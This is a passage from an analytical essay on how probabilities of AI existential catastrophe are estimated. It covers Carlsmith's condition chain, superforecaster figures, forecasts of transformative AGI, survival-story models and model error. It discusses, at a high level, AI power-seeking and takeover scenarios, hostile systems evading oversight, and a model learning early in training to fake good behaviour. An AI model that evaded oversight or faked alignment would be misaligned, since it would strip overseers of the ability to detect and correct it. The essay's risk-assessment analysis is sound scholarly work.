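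Carlsmith's reviewers provide a small test of whether estimates for different stages move together. Six conditions make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them reviewers who gave a higher figure for one condition tended to give a higher figure for the other. That would be unlikely if the pairs were independent, but each condition appears in five of them, and there were only about a dozen reviewers. More importantly, a pattern like this shows only that some reviewers are more worried than others about every condition, not that any of them forgot to update on the earlier ones.

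### The superforecasters' two answers

The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave figures for each condition and for the argument as a whole. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the group's medians as of May 2023.

| Condition | Median, if the earlier conditions hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 80% | 80% |
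| Incentives | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 42% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The medians multiply to about 0.2%. But when the same group estimated the probability that all six conditions would hold, their median was 1%, five times as high.

Optional stages cannot explain this gap, because both figures are for a world where all six conditions hold. The forecasters may have failed to update fully on the earlier conditions, or avoided high figures, and then been more accurate when they considered the scenario as a whole. The survey included questions about the multiple-stage fallacy and about whether their multiplied answer differed from the one they would have given directly.

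However, a gap like this can appear even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two conditions. One gives 10% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the last gives 90% and 10%. The median for each condition is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, so the median product is 9%, nine times as high.

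The direct estimate could also be the less accurate one. Someone who dislikes extreme figures may say 1% when the evidence supports 0.2%, just as they may say 80% for a stage when the evidence supports 95%. A better test is to compare each forecaster's product with that person's own direct estimate, but this would reveal only inconsistency, because there are no past AI catastrophes to show which answer is more accurate.

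On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a higher figure, 2.4%. This doesn't show that 1% was too low, because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and doesn't require Carlsmith's six conditions.

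Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the group's view, because he had not found the written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions. He also regards the last condition, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing the group's 40% for that condition with his 95% would raise their product to 0.5%.

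A factor of five is enough to change the decision about the one-year delay. If the best estimate of 0.05% were five times too low, the real figure would be 0.25%, and the delay would save 2 million lives in expectation, twice the number it would lose. But an assessor shouldn't multiply by five just because this group's two answers differed by that much. They should correct the estimate only if they find a stage that is wrong.

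### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

A forecast about the arrival of AI is easier to check than one about catastrophe, because events have already tested some of its steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate on semiconductors and a strong record in forecasting competitions.

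"Transformative AGI" here means AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at large scale for $25 an hour or less. This is a very high bar, since an AI as intelligent as a person would not meet it if it cost too much to run.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% | Much stronger evidence of success than in 2023 |
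| AGI that learns faster than humans | 40% | Not needed | Largely achieved for much computer work, open for physical work |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | Met for some tasks |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 90% | Open |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% | Money is available, but construction takes years |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% | None so far |
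| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% | None so far |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% | None so far |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** | |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their own framework is a trick, and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. They discuss two possible errors, treating optional stages as necessary and failing to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and cite Silver's forecast as a likely case of one of them. They reply to the first concern that their steps do not assume any particular design of AI, and to the second by pointing to estimates that they changed because of the earlier steps. For example, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than we do today,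 but also to have a higher risk of war, because rival countries would feel threatened. They offer their figure of 41% for 2100 to show that the framework can produce high numbers too.

The 2100 forecast in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" shows that multiplying many steps doesn't have to give a tiny figure, but only because it puts most of the steps at 90% or more. The paper doesn't directly address the habit of avoiding extreme probabilities, and one of its stated principles is to avoid extreme confidence without a strong reason, such as a law of physics. It applies this principle to individual steps, describing it as hard to go above 80% on avoiding war or to come close to 100% on avoiding pandemics. Multiplying ten estimates made this cautiously gives a very confident conclusion, a 99.6% chance that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043.

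They handle dependence better in some places than in others. They estimate a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of generating enough electricity, which would multiply to 29%. But both chances depend on how much computing AGI needs. If it needs little, both are easy, and if it needs a huge amount, both are nearly impossible. They therefore estimate both chances at each of seven levels of need and average the results to get 46%.

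The step on running costs depends on the same unknown. They estimate that an AGI needing as much computing as a human brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour to run in 2023, so the cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Better chips could provide only part of that reduction. They spread their estimate of AGI's computing needs evenly over ten levels, and nearly two-thirds of the 16% comes from the lowest level. So if AGI becomes cheap to run, it probably needs very little computing, and enough chips and electricity should then be much easier to supply. Yet their 46% estimate for chips and electricity gives equal weight to all seven levels of need. Raising it to 90% would about double the total but leave it below 1%.

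### What has happened since 2023

Events have weakened several of the paper's reasons for doubt. Its evidence in 2023 that algorithms were still missing included decades of failure to automate driving and a continuing shortage of radiologists seven years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. It also described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as having little ability to plan or reflect. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the strongest AI models work for long periods on their own and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These models learned to do this in far less than the 20 to 30 years of real-time practice that the paper suggested AGI might need.

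The paper was also too pessimistic about funding. It argued that a single company might find it wildly difficult to raise $100 billion for something so speculative. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Fortune, October 2026), though not all of that is for AI. The paper also took Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion as a sign that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026).

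Other steps look much as they did. By the paper's calculation, replacing a tenth of the world's workers would take about 40 million new robots a year, and manufacturers make far fewer. Chip factories and power stations still take years to build. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but 16 years remain.

If an assessor treats the steps on algorithms and learning as certain, raises the cost step to 80%, and leaves the others unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to about 8%. Raising the step on chips and electricity to 90% as well brings it to 16%. These replacements are rough judgements, and the learning step is not certain for physical work. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers who tried their own numbers would struggle to reach 10%, and three years later a reader can exceed that without great optimism.

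The probabilities of avoiding derailment should rise as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period, leaving many years for a war or pandemic to derail it. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of those risks substantially. If the assessor ignored derailment, the product would be 43%. Early progress has therefore raised the probability of most of the steps at once.

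Most of the reasons for a figure as low as 0.4% are weaker than they were, so an assessor should no longer use it. This doesn't prove that the figure was wrong. Transformative AGI may still not arrive by 2043, and a lack of capable robots could be enough to prevent it.

The multiplied figure is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that the dangers of AI are fairly certain not to become pressing within twenty years, but they also say that cost would be irrelevant to an AI that only had to design one deadly virus. That kind of catastrophe would not require cheap robots or running costs of $25 an hour, which are both stages in the multiplication.

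### Checks for any chain

An assessor can test a multiplied figure in several ways before relying on it:

- Estimate the whole scenario directly before doing the multiplication. If the two answers differ, look for the stage responsible instead of splitting the difference. The direct answer may be the one at fault, since a vivid and detailed story can seem more likely than it is.
- Before estimating a late stage, write down the best explanation for all the earlier ones having happened, and estimate the stage in that world.
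- Work through the same conditions in a different order. The product should be the same, so if it changes, at least one estimate is wrong.
- Merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them as one. A much higher figure than before suggests that the separate estimates were too timid.
- For each stage, ask whether the outcome could happen without it, and add the probability of any such route.
- Raise every estimate slightly and see whether the decision changes. If the catastrophe in the delay example has six equally likely conditions, moving each from 28% to 33% raises the product from 0.05% to 0.13%. The delay then saves slightly more than the million lives it costs.

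## Asking whether catastrophe or survival needs the long chain

An assessor can estimate the risk of catastrophe by listing what must go wrong for catastrophe to happen or what must go right for people to survive, and the choice tends to change the estimate. Suppose catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 12.5%. Now suppose survival requires three things to go right, each with a probability of 80%. The chance of survival is then 51%, which leaves a risk of 49%. This is almost four times the first estimate, even though each success was judged likely.

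*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts conjunctive models, such as Carlsmith's, with disjunctive ones, in which any one condition is enough to cause the disaster. In a disjunctive model, the disaster is at least as likely as its most likely condition. Real disasters usually mix the two structures. A fire might spread because a wire and an alarm both fail, or because of arson alone.

Rewording a list does not by itself change the risk estimate. If catastrophe requires A, B and C, then survival requires only that at least one of them fails. At 50% each, the chance of survival is 87.5%, so the risk is 12.5% either way. The two lists above give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about the world. The catastrophe list assumes that one unmet condition is enough to prevent catastrophe, while the survival list assumes that one is enough to cause it.

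### Soares's case that survival needs the long list

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that Carlsmith's 5% is low largely because Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires a long list of steps. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step something like 50%, so the number of steps determines the result. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's figure is close to the geometric mean of those two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the form of the argument more than any evidence about AI. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more steps, at 77% with three and 69% with six.

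Carlsmith had tried restating the argument positively in an appendix. In the three-step version there is a 35% chance that the dangerous kind of system won't be feasible by 2070. If it is feasible, there is a 65% chance that alignment won't be much harder than building something unsafe but attractive. If alignment is that hard, there is still an 80% chance that deployed systems won't cause an existential catastrophe. Survival needs only one of these, so its probability is

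35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) ≈ 95%.

This restates the 5% risk as the chance of survival. Carlsmith wrote it for readers who think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability. It doesn't answer Soares's objection, because humanity still gets three chances to survive and needs only one.

Soares wanted a version of the argument in which several conditions must all hold for things to go well. In his example, humanity needs to have at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem needs to be fairly easy, and the research culture needs to take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He offers the numbers as an illustration and doesn't endorse them.

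Carlsmith replied that everything then depends on whether humanity needs all three. There is some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 40% chance of surviving whenever at least one requirement failed (an invented figure), the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 53.5% (22.5% + 77.5% × 40%). A list of requirements for survival exaggerates the risk when those requirements are only helpful, and a list of stages leading to catastrophe understates the risk when some of the stages are optional.

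He also thinks that some claims really do have many parts, and that multiplying their probabilities is then appropriate. One example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. In his view, the AI argument has at least two separate stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result, and three is close to the minimum. He doubts that routes outside his six conditions make up even half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, adding them would less than double his 5% estimate.

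Soares later published a much longer list of things that have to go right, covering the state of the world, the technical work and the conduct of whichever organisation builds advanced AI first. He accepts that these successes tend to occur together, because a competent civilisation would manage most of them, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% mainly because he has a low opinion of our civilisation's competence, citing the response to covid as his chief evidence. Carlsmith finds the covid example fairly compelling but points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. So they disagree about how well people would respond to a warning, and neither way of arranging the list can settle that.

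### Lifland's question about a lasting safe state

Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, came to a similar complaint by thinking about board games. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be confident of winning, and Lifland thinks someone assessing the risk should ask how the world could reach such a position with AI. One example is a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down, safe AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and alignment research has time to catch up.

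Carlsmith's conditions make it easy to picture one system, or a few, and ask whether it would take over. But lasting safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that would take over. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of never deploying one. Someone picturing a single careful company would estimate 95%, but the chance that none of the ten ever deploys one is about 60%.

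Carlsmith objected that aiming for a near-ideal future brings in too many other problems, including human misuse of obedient AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland granted this but thought the narrower question still needed an account of which states are stable. That seems right for the long run, but less clearly so for a forecast that ends in 2070, because humanity could reach that date without ever becoming safe if the dangerous systems took longer to build. An assessor who uses Lifland's question should therefore expect a higher figure than Carlsmith's, partly because the question covers a longer period.

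### The same bias in the other direction

If timid estimates make a long list of catastrophe conditions look too unlikely, they do the same to a long list of survival requirements. In Zack Davis's dialogue, the source of the earlier example with 24 parts, a pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become stronger than people, and that developers won't get every fix right on the first critical try. The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. Giving each fix a seemingly generous 95% would make overall success look unlikely even if its true chance were 90%.

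The optimist compares the problem to building image generators. A sceptic could once have listed everything such a program must learn, from hands and birds to pleasing colours, and concluded that it would never work. Those problems turned out to be related, and the programs now exist. One reader of the dialogue replied that developers had many attempts at image generation and that a bad picture harms nobody. That is a fair objection to the analogy, but it doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities, because the pessimist still has to explain why 24 fixes would fail independently.

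Long lists of routes to catastrophe can cause a matching error by making the total risk look too high. If any one route is enough to cause catastrophe and no two can happen together, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. Twenty routes at 2% each give a 40% risk. If the right figure for each were 0.2%, the total would be 4%. People are reluctant to write 0.2% for the same reason they are reluctant to write 99.8%. They also rarely do the addition. Instead, they say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total, which makes the error harder to catch.

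### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start by asking how humanity might survive. The three philosophers name four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
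- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

They compare humanity's prospects to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. The risk is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has failed, and so on. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a permanent loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The estimate covers a few thousand years, a far longer period than Carlsmith's.

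The table gives their imaginary assessors' probabilities that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
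| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper attaches this ratio to their chances of survival, but those differ only about threefold.)

Although the paper is about survival, its arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. Catastrophe requires all four survival stories to fail, so an assessor who gives each failure a 50% probability gets a 1 in 16 chance of catastrophe, as Soares would predict. The speculative-looking claims in Carlsmith's list are steps towards catastrophe, while those in this list are ways of surviving. A sceptic who gives speculative claims low probabilities therefore gets a low risk from Carlsmith's list and a high one from this list. Anyone who fills in both can see how much of their answer comes from a habit of doubting whatever claims they are given.

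Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They think that is too confident. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources, and people will be trying to control them. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years while relying on fallible staff and switches. Even an independent 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would compound to about 63% over a thousand years.

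The 80% for the plateaus looks high as of December 2026. The paper mentions the objection that larger language models will never learn to plan, which is hard to defend now that models carry out long tasks on their own. Giving the technical plateau a 10% chance and keeping the moderate optimist's other figures raises the risk from 6.25% to about 11%.

### Whether the four stories fail together

Each estimate has to take the earlier ones into account, as with Carlsmith's conditions, so it matters whether one problem could defeat several stories. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the stories as "structurally independent", but later accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible safety tools threaten both, and AI systems in conflict with humanity are harder to oversee.

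An assessor estimating oversight therefore has to imagine a world where AI is extremely powerful, governments have failed to ban it, and its goals are hostile. The missing ban suggests that governments find it hard to act together, and hostile systems will try to evade control. If oversight would work 50% of the time in general but only 20% in that world, the moderate optimist's risk is 10% instead of 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly argues that even someone with no view about any layer should expect a higher risk than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate.

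*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much shared failure can matter. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. The paper compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all take few extra resources to use with current systems, but they are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it concerns techniques within the alignment story, but it is a good reason not to count similar safeguards as separate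 chances to prevent disaster.

A single success may also not be enough for survival. In a commentary on the paper, Vredenburgh contrasts a sudden takeover with harm that builds up as AI spreads through connected institutions, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. A technical plateau would not stop fairly weak systems from causing such gradual harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak systems could destroy humanity over several centuries, the plateau would not count as a success. This keeps the model consistent but makes a successful plateau harder to achieve, so an assessor who accepts the reply should assign it a lower probability.

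### Survival stories that nobody listed

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the opposite criticism in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. A list of ways to survive may leave some out and so overstate the risk. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People might survive there without overseeing anything. Adding "anything else" to the list doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains.

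Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. In the hopeful version, aligned systems bargain with hostile ones and secure a share of resources for humanity. In a worse version, the systems fight, or the hostile ones can easily kill people whatever the others do. If the fifth story had a 30% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall to 4.4%, just under the paper's 5%.

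They accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. As a comparison, they note that someone who lists the usual reasons for missing a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, can predict fairly well whether a guest will come. The comparison is weak because people have seen many guests miss parties but have never seen a civilisation live alongside superhuman AI.

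Dung proposes using both approaches. A list of ways to be destroyed leaves some out, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, while a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. The bounds are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. For example, an assessor who ignores failures shared by several ways to survive can get an "upper bound" that is too low.

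### Building both chains

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes someone about to roll a die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. For this problem, the visible star is like the catastrophes an assessor has described, the blanks are like the described ways of surviving, and the hidden sides are everything else.

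An assessor can treat AI risk the same way by listing the conditions that would together cause catastrophe and, separately, those that would together secure survival. The assessor multiplies the probabilities in each list, then adds the two products. If the total is above 100%, at least one product is too high. If it is below 100%, some futures are missing from both lists, the estimates are too low, or both.

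The lists at the start of this section give 12.5% for catastrophe and 51.2% for survival, leaving 36.3% that neither list covers. If the estimates still seem right after rechecking, the next step is to describe the missing futures. Perhaps preparation time is short but the AI systems turn out to be harmless, or a ban fails but the hostile systems block one another. If about a quarter of these futures end in catastrophe, the total risk is about 22%. Splitting the 36.3% equally between catastrophe and survival would give a total risk of 31%, but an equal split would be arbitrary.

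The one-year delay is a harder test because the best estimate of the risk in that case is only 0.05%. If survival had six equally likely requirements, each would need a probability of about 99.99% to match that estimate. An assessor who assigned 99% to each would get a risk of 5.9%, and at that risk the delay would save about 47 million lives in expectation and lose 1 million. Few people can tell 99% from 99.99% by judgement alone, so the 5.9% is an unreliable estimate. But if even one requirement is strictly necessary and has only a 99% chance of holding, the risk is already at least 1%, the worst plausible estimate. The assessor then has to justify more confidence in that requirement, find a way for humanity to survive without it, or abandon the 0.05% estimate.

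## Allowing for the chance that the estimate is wrong

An estimate of 0.05% can pass every check so far and still rest on a mistaken argument. This possibility is called model error, and for very small risks it can matter more than the calculated risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an imaginary report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Out of a billion arguments that look sound, many will have hidden flaws, so the chance of a flaw in this one is probably far greater than one in a billion.

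The full probability therefore has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose an assessor calculates a risk of 0.01%, is 95% confident in the model behind it, and thinks the risk would be 2% if the model is wrong. The calculated risk contributes 0.01% × 95%, or 0.0095%, and the chance that the model is wrong contributes 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the calculated figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance of model error. Refining the calculation would barely change the total, which would still be about 0.10% if the calculated risk fell to 0.001%.

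The same allowance barely changes a moderate estimate. Carlsmith's 5% would become 4.85%, and an estimate of 90% would fall to about 86%. Very small estimates, such as Thorstad's 0.00002%, are the most sensitive to model error. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that figure was flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk would be about 0.01%, roughly 500 times the original estimate.

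In the delay example, the best estimate of 0.05% must already include the chance that the model is wrong. If it were only a calculated figure, the allowance above would raise it to about 0.15%, and the delay would save about 1.2 million lives in expectation, more than the million lost because of it. An assessor who thinks the model has a 5% chance of being wrong must believe the risk in that case is below 1% to keep the total at 0.05%.

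### How often arguments fail

An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. As an example of calculation errors, studies of hospitals suggest that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

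Retractions give a rough lower bound on the share of scientific papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers would not be retracted even under close scrutiny. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the top ones.

Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

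The safety case did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure for the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. An argument can therefore be unsound without the danger being real, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

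### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

That figure is itself a guess. The formula shows where the uncertainty is but can't remove it. In the worked example, changing the figure from 2% to 0.2% lowers the total from 0.11% to about 0.02%, and changing it to 20% raises the total to about 1%.

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Their example assumes that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume this without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had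 worked on the safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this can't settle the disagreement, because it would probably have run safely even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

One way to limit the second figure is to find another argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The collider's safety report argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Even if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and only black holes that shed it quickly could be dangerous in the collider yet harmless when created by cosmic rays. And if stable, neutral black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have created some that destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can still see such stars. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

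How much a flaw in a safety argument matters also depends on how likely disaster would seem without the argument. Dropping a pencil has no known way of destroying the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to bring disaster, so a flaw in the proof that pencils are safe would be no reason to stop dropping them. But researchers can describe ways in which an AI system that can plan, write software and deceive people might cause a catastrophe. They also have no long natural record of the same event happening harmlessly, as cosmic rays provide for particle collisions. If an argument that AI is safe fails, the remaining risk is therefore harder to call negligible.

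Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. They suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In an example where the method raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, this doubt would lower the figure to about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

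If the most important figure is often a guess, a government might reasonably ask whether it should use the result at all. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it should not in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

Past experience provides little basis for estimating the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide little evidence about whether people could build such a system or control it.

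Theory can also provide a basis for an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because physics connects such impacts to the thousands of smaller ones on record. No comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments respond to it.

Estimates of this risk rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

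A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who also knows it but never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

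Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They set aside possible biases in the other direction, partly because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle concerns how governments should justify their actions, and it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

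Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it.

The more general reply is that a government has to do something, and its choice may imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. In the delay example, a government that tries to maximize the expected number of lives saved and rejects the delay is acting as if the risk were below about 0.125%. Leaving that figure unstated makes it harder to challenge.

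This is a good reply to someone who claims to need no view about the risk, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument. A choice implies a probability only if the government is comparing expected gains and losses. A government that instead requires publicly defensible evidence before it restricts anyone may reject the delay whether the estimated risk is 0.05% or 1%. The exact number also doesn't matter for a policy that is worthwhile at any plausible risk, such as protecting power stations from hackers. The delay is a harder case because it is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough.

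### How the forecasters have done so far

Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about forecasts of AI's abilities, because these can be checked within a few years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a follow-up to its tournament, which showed that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. On three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved by mid-2025 chances of between 7% and 20%, and the experts between 21% and 44%.

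AI has since advanced far beyond Olympiad problems, so the error looks larger now than it did in 2025. The error also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone using the tournament's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the settled questions about AI, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the settled questions on all subjects.

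This does not show that 0.38% was too low by any particular amount. The superforecasters were wrong about how soon AI would become capable, which affects conditions such as Carlsmith's feasibility. They may still be right that capable AI would be controllable, or that people would stop it in time. Their low figures for Carlsmith's later conditions concerned those questions, which the Olympiad does not test. An assessor has good reason to raise the part of a superforecaster's estimate that depends on slow progress and to leave the rest unchanged until there is evidence about it.

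### The estimates of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the dispute over these numbers reached a much larger audience. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. The post drew 156 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and wrote of human extinction from AI, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

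Critics objected more to the 10% estimate than to the worry behind it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number sounds scientific but isn't based on data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that the public will treat 10% from someone in Hubinger's job as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that making up a number is easier than keeping track of all the considerations.

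Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and not a measurement, but the lack of data is an equally good objection to a confident figure of 0.01%. Hubinger has close knowledge of the systems and of how well current safety methods work. That knowledge helps in judging some of the conditions for catastrophe, such as how hard alignment is, but it helps much less with others, such as how governments would react to a disaster.

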